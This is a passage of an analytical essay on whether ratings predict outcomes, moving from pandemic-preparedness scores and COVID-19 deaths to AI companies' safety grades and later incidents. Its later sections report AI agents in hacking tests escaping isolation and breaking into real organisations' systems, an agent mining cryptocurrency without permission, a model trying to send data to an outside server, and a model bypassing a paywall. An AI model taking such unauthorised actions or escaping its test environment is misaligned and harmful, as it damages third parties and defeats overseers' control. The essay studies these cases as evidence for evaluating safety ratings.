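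Goldschmidt thought the early critics had judged the index too quickly. But he also thought it had little value as a forecast, because national income per head predicted excess deaths in his 20 countries about as well.

### Replacing reported deaths

In *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023) tried to correct two faults in the outcome measure, reported deaths. First, countries with better laboratories and records count more of their deaths, a form of disclosure bias that could also distort counts of AI incidents. Second, countries with high scores tend to have older populations, who were much more likely to die of COVID-19.

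Both faults are systematic, whereas random noise would only weaken the correlation. If countries with higher scores also produce more complete counts, a useful rating can appear harmful.

The researchers dealt with the first fault by using excess deaths, the number of deaths from any cause minus the number expected in normal times. This measure does not require a doctor to diagnose COVID-19, and it includes people who died of something else because the hospitals were full. The figures, for 2020 and 2021, came from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), a research centre at the University of Washington.

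To adjust for age, they needed to know how many deaths to expect in a country with a given mix of young and old. Only 22 countries had published sufficiently detailed deaths by age, so the researchers borrowed the pattern from one of them, the United States. For each country, they multiplied the number of people in each age group by the American COVID-19 death rate for that group, then added up the results. Dividing the country's excess deaths by this total gives the comparative mortality ratio:

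ratio for country c = excess deaths in c / Σ (u × p)

Here u is the American death rate in an age group, p is the number of people of that age in country c, and Σ means the sum over all age groups. A ratio above 1 means more people died than would have died if everyone had faced the American death rate for their age.

Suppose two invented countries, Northland and Southland, have 10 million people each. Northland has a high preparedness score and 2 million people aged 65 or over, while Southland has a low score and 400,000 people in that age group. In the reference country, COVID-19 killed 0.5 of every 1,000 people under 65 and 10 of every 1,000 people aged 65 or over.

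| | Northland | Southland |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths under 65 | 8,000,000 × 0.0005 = 4,000 | 9,600,000 × 0.0005 = 4,800 |
| Expected deaths at 65 or over | 2,000,000 × 0.01 = 20,000 | 400,000 × 0.01 = 4,000 |
| Total expected deaths | 24,000 | 8,800 |
| Reported COVID-19 deaths | 15,300 | 2,640 |
| Excess deaths | 18,000 | 13,200 |
| Comparative mortality ratio | 18,000 / 24,000 = 0.75 | 13,200 / 8,800 = 1.5 |

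Northland reports almost six times as many deaths as Southland. When the comparison uses excess deaths, which include the 80 per cent that Southland missed, Northland has only about a third more. After adjusting for age, Northland's ratio is half Southland's, so Northland, which has the higher preparedness score, has done better.

The same thing happened with real countries. Across 183 of them, the correlation between the index and excess deaths per head was 0.11, too weak to distinguish from chance. With the comparative mortality ratio, it was −0.39. Both measures use excess deaths, so the change came entirely from adjusting for age. Countries with an index score five points higher had a ratio about 0.21 lower, after the researchers allowed for national income per head.

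The choice of reference country made almost no difference. Ratios based on any of the other 21 countries correlated with the American ones at 0.98 or more. But all 22 countries are in Europe, North America or north-east Asia. Ledesma and colleagues cite evidence that the risk of death rises less steeply with age in poorer countries. If so, American rates underestimate expected deaths in a young, poor country, which makes its ratio too high. Since such countries mostly have low scores, this error would make the index seem to predict outcomes better than it does.

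A follow-up paper, *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* (Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues, 2024), estimated that high-income countries had reported about 75 per cent of their COVID-19 deaths and sub-Saharan Africa about 9 per cent. It then corrected deaths in the first 100 days after each country's first case, first for under-reporting and then also for age. A 10 per cent higher index score was associated with 3 per cent higher reported deaths, 7 per cent lower estimated total deaths, and 16 per cent lower age-adjusted total deaths. Only the last difference was clearly more than chance.

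*Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse* (Markovic, Salom and colleagues, 2022), from a group at the University of Belgrade, was less favorable to the index. The study measured how often infected people died relative to how often they recovered in 85 countries during the first wave. In a simple comparison, the well-prepared countries again looked worse. When the researchers considered many factors together, an older population was by far the most important, an early start to the epidemic also mattered, and the index contributed little. This removes most of the evidence that preparedness did harm, but it doesn't show that preparedness saved lives.

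### Three estimates of the same deaths

Ledesma and colleagues' result depends heavily on whose estimate of excess deaths they used. When they repeated the calculation with estimates from WHO and from *The Economist*, the relationship between the index and deaths disappeared.

The three sources disagree most about countries with poor death records. IHME had to estimate excess deaths with a statistical model for almost all of sub-Saharan Africa and Asia, and the other two groups also fill gaps with models. In countries with index scores below 40, IHME's estimates are generally two to three times as high as WHO's. In the invented example, dividing Southland's estimate by 2.5 would give it 5,280 excess deaths and a ratio of 0.6. Southland would then appear to have done better than Northland, although only the estimate had changed.

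Ledesma and colleagues argue that IHME's figures may be better. The WHO and *Economist* ratios still rise with reported deaths, which are known to be far too low in many poor countries. A study that tested bodies in Zambia found about ten times as many COVID-19 deaths as officials had reported. It is reasonable to expect a large undercount, but this does not show that IHME's model assigns the missing deaths to the right countries. A model has to estimate them from other facts about a country. If those facts include wealth or the quality of health care, which are also associated with a high index score, some of the correlation may come from the model itself.

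The authors also had a stake in the answer. Three of the eight worked at NTI, and one of them, Jessica Bell, had written the index's 2021 report with Jennifer Nuzzo, another of the eight. The authors declared no competing interests. But they reported the two failed replications themselves, and their data are public. They used the 2021 edition of the index, which came out after most of the deaths they were counting, but got nearly identical results with the 2019 edition.

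Their conclusion is harder to defend than their calculations. They write that the analysis "confirms the expected relationship" between preparedness and deaths, but also that nobody intended the index to predict how countries would respond. They can't count a match with deaths as evidence for the index unless they would also count a mismatch as evidence against it.

One way around the dispute is to study only countries that recorded their deaths properly. *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) covers 59 countries with complete monthly death records from 2015 to 2024 and an index score. It measures each year's excess deaths as a percentage of the deaths predicted from the country's own earlier trend. This removes much of the effect of age, because an old population has more deaths in ordinary years too.

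Countries with higher scores had fewer excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, so the negative relationship is not just a product of IHME's model. But when Jang and colleagues looked at advanced and emerging economies separately, the relationship weakened, and in most years it was not statistically significant in either group. Much of the overall correlation came from the difference between the two groups, since advanced economies had a higher average score (57.9, compared with 47.4 for emerging ones) and fewer excess deaths.

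These groups came from the International Monetary Fund's existing classification, whereas Schmidt and Houang found their groups of American states by looking at their results. Even so, splitting 59 countries leaves two small samples with a narrower range of scores, which makes a modest benefit hard to detect. The 59 are also mostly richer countries, so the result is weak evidence about whether a higher score would save lives in a poor country.

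### Which parts of the index went with fewer deaths

Someone deciding which capacities to fund needs to know which ones helped, and the total score hides large differences between them. Ledesma and colleagues correlated each part of the index with the comparative mortality ratio, using IHME's death figures.

| Part of the index | Correlation with the mortality ratio |
|---|---|
| Whole index | −0.39 |
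| Risk environment | −0.59 |
| Government effectiveness, within risk environment | −0.60 |
| Infrastructure, within risk environment | −0.52 |
| Capacity of clinics and hospitals | −0.41 |
| Emergency planning | −0.27 |
| Laboratory systems | −0.14 |
| Exercising response plans | −0.12 |
| Emergency response operation | −0.03 |

Government effectiveness alone predicted deaths better than the whole index did. Its correlation of −0.60 corresponds to 36 per cent of the variation in the mortality ratio, compared with 15 per cent for the whole index and about 0.1 per cent for emergency response operation. Risk environment was also the only category still associated with fewer deaths when the researchers used the estimates from WHO and *The Economist*. That makes it the best-supported part of the index, but it has the least to do with preparing for epidemics. A well-run country with good roads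 and low political risk will probably cope better with most disasters.

Jang and colleagues similarly treat the index mainly as a sign of a country's broader institutional and economic strength. In their analysis of deaths in 2021, risk environment again contributed most, although early detection was also clearly related to lower mortality. This is mainly a question of construct validity, because the index may predict deaths by measuring good government rather than preparedness. A donor who pays for an emergency operations centre would raise a country's score without making its government more effective.

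Emergency centres and exercises may be useful despite the weak correlations. Graders worked from public documents, so they may have missed plans that a government kept private. An item also cannot predict much if most countries score about the same on it, just as a measure of aspirin use predicts little when nearly all hospitals give aspirin. And an exercise may help only if officials fix the weaknesses it reveals, but a record that the exercise took place does not show whether they did. Still, NTI could not cite these results as evidence that the operational parts of its index predict outcomes.

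### Islands

Early in 2021, Baum and colleagues suggested that the index neglected geography, because islands could close their borders to keep the virus out. Researchers later analysed 49 islands separately from 145 other countries and territories. The correlation between the index and age-adjusted excess deaths was −0.53 outside the islands but only −0.17 on them, which could easily be chance. Islands scored slightly lower on average but had far fewer excess deaths, about 59 per 100,000 people compared with 155 elsewhere.

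Mixing the two groups had made the index look less useful than it was for most countries. But the comparison also exposed a fault in the index. One item gives countries a higher score if they have not recently restricted trade or travel because of disease. Outside the islands, countries that scored higher on this item had more excess deaths. The item may make sense as a measure of compliance with international rules, which discourage unnecessary border closures, but it seems to have given higher scores to countries that were less ready for COVID-19.

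The better correlation outside the islands relies on estimates from a research programme that IHME coordinates, so it does not independently support IHME's figures.

### Choosing the outcome after seeing the result

When a rating does not match an outcome, either measure may be flawed, and the correlation alone cannot show which. Early critics assumed that the index was wrong, while its defenders blamed the death counts. Both were partly right, because raw death counts were a poor measure of how well countries had coped, and several parts of the index had little relationship with deaths even after the counts were corrected.

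Researchers have to test each measure separately to find out whether the rating or the outcome measure is wrong. The Zambian study tested reported deaths by examining bodies, without using preparedness scores. Researchers could test the index in a similar way by comparing its answers with what inspectors find in a country's laboratories and emergency centres.

Researchers who keep trying new outcome measures to make the rating look right can usually find one that does. Published correlations between preparedness scores and COVID-19 deaths already vary widely.

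| Study | Outcome | Countries | Correlation with the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldschmidt | Reported deaths per head, July 2020 | 20 in Europe | 0.52 |
| Baum and colleagues | Reported deaths per head, October 2020 | Worldwide | 0.35 |
| Ledesma and colleagues | Excess deaths per head, 2020–2021 | 183 | 0.11 |
| Ledesma and colleagues | Excess deaths adjusted for age, 2020–2021 | 183 | −0.39 |
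| Goldschmidt | Reported deaths per head, end of 2021 | 20 in Europe | −0.71 |

A researcher who can choose among four death counts, four dates, two ways of treating age and two ways of treating islands can calculate 4 × 4 × 2 × 2 = 64 correlations between the index and deaths. Suppose the index had no real relationship with deaths and she tried ten of these correlations. If the ten were independent, the chance that at least one would be significant at the 5 per cent level would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. Analyses of the same pandemic overlap, so the real chance is lower, but still well above 5 per cent.

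People tend to check a disappointing result harder than a welcome one, so even honest people correct more of the errors that count against them. If the first studies had found fewer deaths in countries with high preparedness scores, the index's publishers would probably have had little reason to look for faults in the death counts.

Adjusting death rates for age deserves more trust than choosing between IHME's and WHO's death estimates. Epidemiologists routinely adjusted for age long before the index existed, and Haider and colleagues had found that age mattered in 2020, before anyone knew that adjusting for it would help the index. A researcher could therefore have justified the adjustment without seeing the result. The choice between IHME's and WHO's estimates is much less settled, and it determines whether the index passes. Until someone settles it with better records, the fairest summary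 of the worldwide evidence includes all three estimates.

Before the next pandemic, NTI could publish its plan for testing the index. The plan would have to specify the edition of the index, the source of the death figures, the period, and how the test will adjust for age and treat islands and national income. It should also state how weak a correlation would count as failure. With 60 countries, chance alone can easily produce a correlation of 0.25 in either direction, so a test limited to countries with complete death records could detect only a fairly strong relationship.

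An analysis plan written in advance can still be flawed. The 1918 influenza killed unusually many young adults, so a plan that used COVID-19's death rates by age would give the wrong expected deaths in a pandemic like it. The plan should therefore specify how researchers will estimate the new disease's rates, rather than set the rates in advance. If they later find an unforeseen flaw, they can publish both the planned and corrected results and explain the change.

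## What the current grades of AI companies measure

The first edition of the Global Health Security Index came out before COVID-19, so COVID-19 deaths could not have affected countries' scores. Researchers testing the grades of AI companies don't always have this advantage. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute added companies' past incidents to the evidence for its AI Safety Index. Readers now learn more about harm that has already happened, but it is harder to find out whether the grades predict harm.

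### How the institute grades companies

The institute's staff gathered evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators, such as whether a company pays outsiders who find flaws in its models. They used public documents, benchmark results, news reports and a 35-question survey, which five companies answered. They stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026 and sent it to seven experts in AI research and governance.

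The indicators fall into six domains, and each expert graded the companies from A+ to F in the domains closest to their own field. The institute set no weights for the indicators within a domain, so one reviewer could base a grade mainly on benchmarks and another mainly on lawsuits. The institute converted the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, and averaged the reviewers' grades in each domain. A company's overall score is the average of its six domain scores.

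| Company | Overall score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
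| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

All six domains count equally. Existential safety, which concerns preparations for AI systems that match or exceed human abilities, has four indicators and counts as much as information sharing, which has ten.

Nobody outside the institute can calculate how closely the reviewers agreed, because it keeps their individual grades confidential. Their agreement matters most where scores are close. Z.ai is 0.01 ahead of Alibaba Cloud. Even if all seven experts graded a domain, one of them could raise a company's overall score by about 0.02 (1 / (7 × 6)) by grading it one full letter higher in that domain.

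The scores are at least stable. For the eight companies in both editions, the letter grades from the previous winter correlate at about 0.93 with the summer scores. But mostly the same experts graded both editions, and 35 of the 37 indicators were the same, so any mistakes in the winter grades could easily have recurred in the summer.

### How much harm is in "Current Harms"

The institute describes Current Harms as covering "demonstrated safety outcomes rather than commitments or processes". Yet seven of its nine indicators are benchmark scores or safeguards:

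- Four indicators come from benchmarks: HELM Safety and AIR-Bench, both run by Stanford University, TrustLLM, and a collection from the Center for AI Safety. Among other things, they test whether a model refuses harmful requests and whether it lies under pressure.
- Three concern safeguards and policies: whether users can remove a model's protections by training it further, whether the company marks AI-generated text and images so that others can recognise them, and how it treats users' data.
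- One concerns the company's military work.
- One covers major safety incidents and the company's response.

The indicators for military work and incidents are new in this edition. The benchmarks measure what a model did, but in a test, where nobody could be hurt.

Some of the evidence on safeguards is weaker than it looks. The institute wants to know which companies actually watermark their output, but it enters "Yes" for DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud because a Chinese national standard requires watermarking. The safeguards can also conflict. Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, counts against a company because anyone can then remove the model's protections. It also counts in the company's favour under privacy, because users can run the model on their own computers.

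For the incident indicator, the grading sheets in Appendix A list publicly reported events "where serious potential or actual harm occurred". They describe each company's incidents in prose, usually with its response, but don't count them, score their severity or adjust for exposure. The entries range from lawsuits over deaths that families blame on chatbots to the theft of Mistral's source code. Some incidents are listed because companies reported them. Alibaba's researchers, for example, described how one of their AI agents had started mining cryptocurrency without permission. A more secretive company could have kept such an event off its record.

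If a reviewer weighted the nine Current Harms indicators equally, incidents would make up a ninth of that domain's score and less than 2 per cent of the overall score. They seem to have counted for more. The model from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, scored the same as Google DeepMind's on three of the four benchmark indicators and better on the fourth, yet xAI received an F for Current Harms and Google DeepMind a C. Google DeepMind has better watermarking, but reviewers also criticised xAI for the mass production of sexual images, including images of children, with its Grok model. Those incidents probably explain much of the gap.

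The institute calls benchmark performance in this domain a floor and thinks its evidence probably understates the scope of harm.

### Poor practice or poor disclosure

The institute cannot verify what companies say, and it admits that it has difficulty telling poor transparency from poor strategy and implementation. In the governance domain, for example, some reviewers found "not much to evaluate" at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral. Others pointed out that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers at these companies. All three received an F, which could mean that they govern themselves badly or that they publish little about their governance.

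The five companies that answered the survey hold the top five places, and the four that did not hold the bottom four. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, but answering also gives reviewers more to credit and is itself one of the ten information-sharing indicators. Another indicator is whether the company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A company that openly rejects the statement could lose marks for information sharing without having hidden anything.

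### The ranking without Current Harms

Comparing the grades with incidents requires a score that leaves out Current Harms. The institute publishes domain grades only as letters, but a reader can convert them to numbers and average them. For xAI, the average of the other five domains is (0.7 + 1.0 + 0 + 0 + 1.0) / 5 = 0.54.

| Company | Published score | Average of all six letters | Average without Current Harms |
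|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 2.55 | 2.52 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 2.10 | 2.12 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 1.95 | 1.94 |
| Meta | 1.32 | 1.05 | 1.12 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | 0.57 | 0.34 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| xAI | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.14 |

The top four companies keep their places. xAI rises from seventh to fifth, Z.ai drops from fifth to seventh, and DeepSeek and Mistral tie for last.

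These figures are approximate because the letter grades are rounded. The average of the six letters is below the published score for every company, so the institute apparently rounds down, and an F can mean any score from 0 to almost 0.7. Alibaba Cloud's letter average is higher than Z.ai's even with all six domains included.

Starting from the published score gives a more careful estimate. xAI's six domain scores add up to about 6 × 0.65 = 3.9. If its F for Current Harms is worth between 0 and 0.7, the other five domains average between 0.64 and 0.78. The same calculation gives 0.66 to 0.72 for Z.ai and 0.64 to 0.70 for Alibaba Cloud. The three companies are therefore roughly level without Current Harms, and we can't tell from the published figures which of them should be fifth.

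### A rating of frameworks alone

SaferAI's 2025 assessment is narrower and more detailed. Stelling and colleagues used their 65 weighted criteria to score twelve companies' safety frameworks, giving each framework between 0 and 100 per cent on each criterion according to how fully the text addresses it. The criteria cover four equally weighted areas: how a company identifies risks, analyses them, reduces them and governs the whole process. Anthropic scored 26, 21, 41 and 49 per cent in these areas, an average of about 34.

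| Company | Score for its framework |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% |
| OpenAI | 33% |
| G42 | 24% |
| Meta | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% |
| Amazon, Microsoft | 18% |
| NVIDIA, xAI | 16% |
| Magic | 11% |
| Naver | 10% |
| Cohere | 8% |

The scores are low partly because the researchers chose a demanding standard. A framework that combined the twelve companies' best provision for each criterion would score only 54 per cent.

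The assessment records whether a framework contains a commitment, not whether the commitment is adequate. A company can earn points for defining the level of danger at which it will act, even if that level is so high that the company would respond to a dangerous model too late.

One researcher scored three of the areas and another scored governance. Two colleagues then reviewed the scores, and the team revised them until few disagreements remained. This probably removed errors, but it does not show how often two people scoring independently would agree. Outsiders could find out, because SaferAI published its reasons and supporting quotations for all 780 scores.

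SaferAI also discloses that it helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that finished third. That help may have made the framework better or only closer to SaferAI's criteria, and the score would rise in either case.

### A rating of openness

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored thirteen companies only on what they disclose. Its 100 indicators cover matters such as the sources of their training data, the energy they use and how many people use their products. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14. The average was about 41. A middle group of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Amazon, DeepSeek and Alibaba averaged 36.

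An index of openness measures disclosure, so it doesn't have to separate poor disclosure from poor practice. But it also partly measures cooperation with the graders. Companies that prepared their own reports for the index scored much higher, and Wan and colleagues say that the scores depend considerably on the effort companies put in.

The average was 58 in 2024. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI announced the new results under the headline *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (Stanford HAI, 2025). But the researchers had also added companies and, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), set stricter criteria for several indicators. Some of the fall may therefore come from the stricter criteria, but some of it is real. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy used for training, and in 2025 it no longer did.

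Two of the 100 indicators reward companies for disclosing security incidents and misuse of their models. A company that reports such an incident can gain a point for transparency, and the same incident can then appear on the Future of Life Institute's grading sheet.

### How far the ratings agree

Only five companies appear in all three ratings.

| Company | SaferAI's score for the framework | AI Safety Index, framework grade | AI Safety Index, overall score | Transparency group |
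|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- | 2.66 | Middle |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | 2.28 | Middle |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | 2.01 | Middle |
| Meta | 21% | C- | 1.32 | Middle |
| xAI | 16% | D | 0.65 | Bottom |

SaferAI's scores have a correlation of about 0.90 with the institute's grades for frameworks. This is limited evidence because it covers only five companies, and the institute took its framework indicators from SaferAI, which also supplied evidence. The institute's reviewers gave their own grades, and some companies had revised their frameworks between the two assessments, but both groups looked for much the same things.

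Graders who use different evidence agree less. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21 per cent and Google DeepMind 20, whereas AI Lab Watch, a project by Zach Stein-Perlman, gave Meta 5 per cent and Google DeepMind 20. Stelling's team explains that Meta's framework makes firmer commitments, while other ratings also consider safety research and reports on individual models. The transparency index and the AI Safety Index both put xAI and Mistral near the bottom. But the transparency index places Anthropic and DeepSeek in the same middle group, although the institute gave Anthropic a C+ and DeepSeek an F.

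As with the two pandemic preparedness ratings, even close agreement between graders would not show that their grades predict outcomes.

### When the outcome is already in the grade

Criterion contamination is the error of testing a rating against an outcome that is already part of it. This produces a correlation even when the rest of the rating is worthless. Suppose a grader gives each company one score for its practices and another for its past record of incidents, where a better record scores higher, and averages the two. The average will correlate with the incident record even if the practices score is unrelated to it.

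| Company | Practices | Incident record | Overall rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| D | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Companies with good practices have the same average incident record here as companies with bad ones, so the correlation between practices and incidents is 0. The overall rating still has a correlation of 2 / √(2 × 4) ≈ 0.71 with the incident record, but only because the rating includes that record, so this correlation is not a successful test of the rating.

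The effect shrinks when the outcome is a smaller part of the rating. If a rating averages six uncorrelated domains with equal variance, and one of them is the incident record, the expected correlation between the rating and the incident record is 1 / √6 ≈ 0.41. That is about as strong as the pandemic index's best worldwide result after adjustment for age. In the AI Safety Index, incidents are only one indicator within a domain, so the effect is probably smaller, but nobody can calculate it without knowing how much weight each reviewer gave them.

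Leaving out Current Harms may not remove the influence of incidents on the grades. The institute gave every reviewer the full set of grading sheets, including the list of incidents, so a notorious lawsuit could have lowered a company's grade for governance as well. The scale for grading risk assessment even refers to how well a company controls serious harms. Across the nine companies, the letter grades for Current Harms have a correlation of about 0.74 with the average of the other five domains, but this doesn't establish that better practices go with less harm, because the incidents could have affected both.

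Including incidents is still reasonable if the aim is to summarise what people know about a company. Motor insurers look at past claims because drivers who have had several crashes are more likely to have another. But a test of the grades has to use incidents that reviewers could not have known about. The Future of Life Institute warns that the index may miss events after 3 June 2026, which makes those events suitable for a test.

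Even then, companies with many incidents before June will probably have many afterwards too, so a grade that takes earlier incidents into account may predict later ones only for that reason. A researcher would have to check whether the grades predict later incidents better than the earlier record alone does. The institute could make this easier by having reviewers grade companies' practices before they see the incidents, and by publishing exact scores with and without the incidents included.

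## Checking the grades of AI companies against incidents

Between July and September 2026, the public learned that models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had entered other organisations' computer systems without permission. These companies have the four highest scores among the nine companies in the AI Safety Index, which looks bad for the index. The cases test the grades more fairly than the incidents on the Future of Life Institute's grading sheets do, because none was public when the institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June.

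### The break-ins of 2026

Many of the cases happened during tests of how well a model can hack, in which an agent (an AI system that works through a long task by itself) tries to break into a simulated network. Several agents could reach the internet and attacked real organisations instead.

| Company | Index score | What its models entered | When it happened | When it became public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
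| Anthropic | 2.66 | Systems of three organisations | From April | 30 July |
| Anthropic | | Other outside systems | January | 9 September |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data | July | 21 July |
| OpenAI | | Outside systems, in a contractor's tests | May | By August |
| OpenAI | | A German-language wiki and other sites | By early September | Early September |
| OpenAI | | An Australian government site for health statistics | 18 June | 24 September |
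| Google | 2.01 | Three companies | May | 18 September |
| Meta | 1.32 | One company | May | 5 August |
| Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek, Mistral | 0.88 to 0.33 | No reported case | | |

Most of these dates come from Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026). The wiki and Anthropic's January case come from Reuters' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*. OpenAI (2026) itself announced the Hugging Face break-in, and it treats the cases at outside testers as separate. Constantin's *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (2026) dates the contractor's tests at all four companies to May, but Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) dates the company's earliest cases to April.

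The blank row for the other five companies is less certain than the rest of the table. The Associated Press lists no break-in by their models, but its timeline is not a systematic search. There has been at least one near miss. According to Mehr News' *تلاش مدل هوش مصنوعی کوهر برای ارسال داده به سرور خارجی*, a model from Alibaba's Qwen family tried to send a small piece of test data to an outside server while the Canadian company Cohere was testing it, but the test environment blocked the attempt.

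Even for the four companies with cases, the total depends on how a researcher counts. Anthropic's first three incidents took place in six test runs, four of which hit the same organisation, while Google made one announcement about three companies. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing described "previously undisclosed" failures by four models, in sessions of 10 to 34 hours. In its own assessment, Anthropic gives the same range for its four incidents, so these are almost certainly the same four. Someone working from news reports could easily count them twice. Recording only whether a company had a case is safer.

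### One chance in 126

The four companies that had cases were also the four with the highest scores. There are 9 × 8 × 7 × 6 / (4 × 3 × 2 × 1) = 126 ways to choose four companies out of nine, so if cases struck companies at random, the probability of this match would be 1 in 126, or about 0.8 per cent. If each company is coded as 1 if it had a case and 0 if it did not, the correlation between scores and cases is about 0.89, meaning that companies with higher scores were more likely to have had a break-in.

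This calculation wrongly assumes that every company was equally likely to have a case and that a case at one company did not make a case at another more likely.

All four companies used the same contractor, the Israeli security firm Irregular, to test their models. According to Constantin, Irregular confirmed that the breaches in its tests at the four companies were part of the same issue. In Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*, its chief executive, Dan Lahav, blamed human error and time pressure, and said that Irregular had not configured the controls that should have isolated the tests. If one contractor's mistake caused the cases at all four companies, a researcher has one event rather than four, and which companies had a breach mostly reflects which ones hired Irregular.

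Without Irregular's tests, Google and Meta would drop off the list. OpenAI would stay because of Hugging Face, the wiki and the Australian site. Anthropic would have only lesser cases, such as one in which Claude bypassed a paywall to read aggregate voter counts. That would leave one company with clear break-ins, and a company picked at random has a 4 in 9 chance of being among the top four.

The grades also depend on how much a company tests. The institute's six indicators for risk assessment include tests for dangerous capabilities such as hacking, and tests by outsiders before release. All four companies with cases have higher grades in this domain than the other five. Only a company that tests whether its models can hack can have a break-in during such a test, so hiring a firm like Irregular may raise both a company's grade and its risk of a break-in. This could produce a positive correlation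 between grades and break-ins even if the tests eventually make models safer.

An agent also has to be good at hacking to get into a real company's systems. The four companies make some of the most capable models, whereas DeepSeek had no model among the top ten when the Future of Life Institute selected companies for its index, according to the institute. Rich companies can afford both strong models and large safety teams. A researcher would have to compare equally capable models from companies with different grades to separate the effect of safety practices from that of capability.

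### Who looks for incidents, and who tells

Disclosure bias could reverse a comparison. Suppose a careful company has four break-ins, finds them all and publishes them, while a careless company has twelve, finds three and publishes one. The public record would show four break-ins at the careful company and one at the careless company, which had three times as many. For a similar reason, the first pandemic comparisons made countries with good death records look worse than they were.

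Anthropic's cases show how much the known incidents depend on whether a company looks for them. After OpenAI announced the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found its first three incidents. The two affected organisations it had managed to reach had not noticed anything. Without the review, Anthropic's row in the table might still be blank. The review missed a set of test runs in which the company later found the January case. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, the records of what its models did, and found no other case as serious.

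But disclosure bias does not explain every case, because some came out without the company volunteering them. Google disclosed its break-ins after The Wall Street Journal asked about them. Australia's prime minister announced the one at the health statistics site and complained that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal it. OpenAI chose not to disclose the hijacking of the wiki until Reuters reported it. Reporters and researchers probably watch the best-known companies most closely, though, so outside detection may also be biased against companies at the top of the index.

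Irregular's mistake allows an unusual comparison of how quickly companies disclose the same problem. Irregular says it told the developers concerned in late July. Anthropic (graded B+ for information sharing) published its account on 30 July, Meta (D+) on 5 August, and Google (B-) on 18 September. A reader of the grades would have expected Google to disclose before Meta. This is only one episode, and the companies may have needed different amounts of time to investigate, but the comparison is based on an action instead of a policy.

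Because of these delays, the result also depends on the date of the count. On 1 August, a researcher would have found cases only at Anthropic and OpenAI. She would have added Meta a week later and Google in late September. Anthropic's January case took eight months to become public, and the Australian case took 98 days. Other cases may take longer, so a researcher should probably wait at least a year after the last event in her study before she finishes counting.

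### Other harms, other rankings

A count of abusive images suggests the opposite. In January 2026, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaigning nonprofit, estimated from a sample that xAI's Grok model had produced about three million sexualised images in eleven days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. On this outcome, xAI, which ranked seventh in the index, stands out as the worst of the nine companies.

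The Future of Life Institute names OpenAI and Google, which rank second and third in the index, among the companies sued over claims that chatbots encouraged or affirmed self-harm before users' suicides.

| Outcome | Companies that stand out | Place in the index | Do better grades go with less harm? | Chance of such a pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break-ins | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta | 1st to 4th | No | 1 in 126 that four random companies are the top four |
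| Lawsuits over deaths | OpenAI, Google | 2nd and 3rd | No | 1 in 6 that two random companies are both in the top four |
| Abusive images | xAI | 7th | Yes | 1 in 3 that one random company is in the bottom three |

Choosing abusive images to defend the index, or break-ins to attack it, would not be a fair test if the choice were made after seeing the table. The images and many of the lawsuits also came before June, so reviewers could already use them as evidence. Without its grade for Current Harms, xAI could rank fifth instead of seventh, which would make its rank even weaker evidence for the index.

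Exposure distorts both comparisons. OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, has far more users than Mistral's, so more of its users will die by suicide in any year, whatever the chatbot tells them. Lawyers also have more reason to sue a rich company. Outsiders could sample many of Grok's images because it posted them publicly on the social network X, but nobody outside a company can sample the images that its users make in private.

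### What nine companies can show

Even a perfect count of harm would leave a researcher with only nine companies. The probability that a study detects a relationship that really exists is its statistical power, and researchers usually want at least 80 per cent. To calculate it for a correlation r, they first convert r into

z = ½ × ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

where ln is the natural logarithm. Chance typically moves z by about 1/√(n − 3), where n is the number of companies. A result counts as significant at the 5 per cent level if z is at least 1.96 times this amount. For a study to reach that level 80 per cent of the time, the true z has to be about 2.8 times this amount, which leaves a margin of 0.84 for bad luck.

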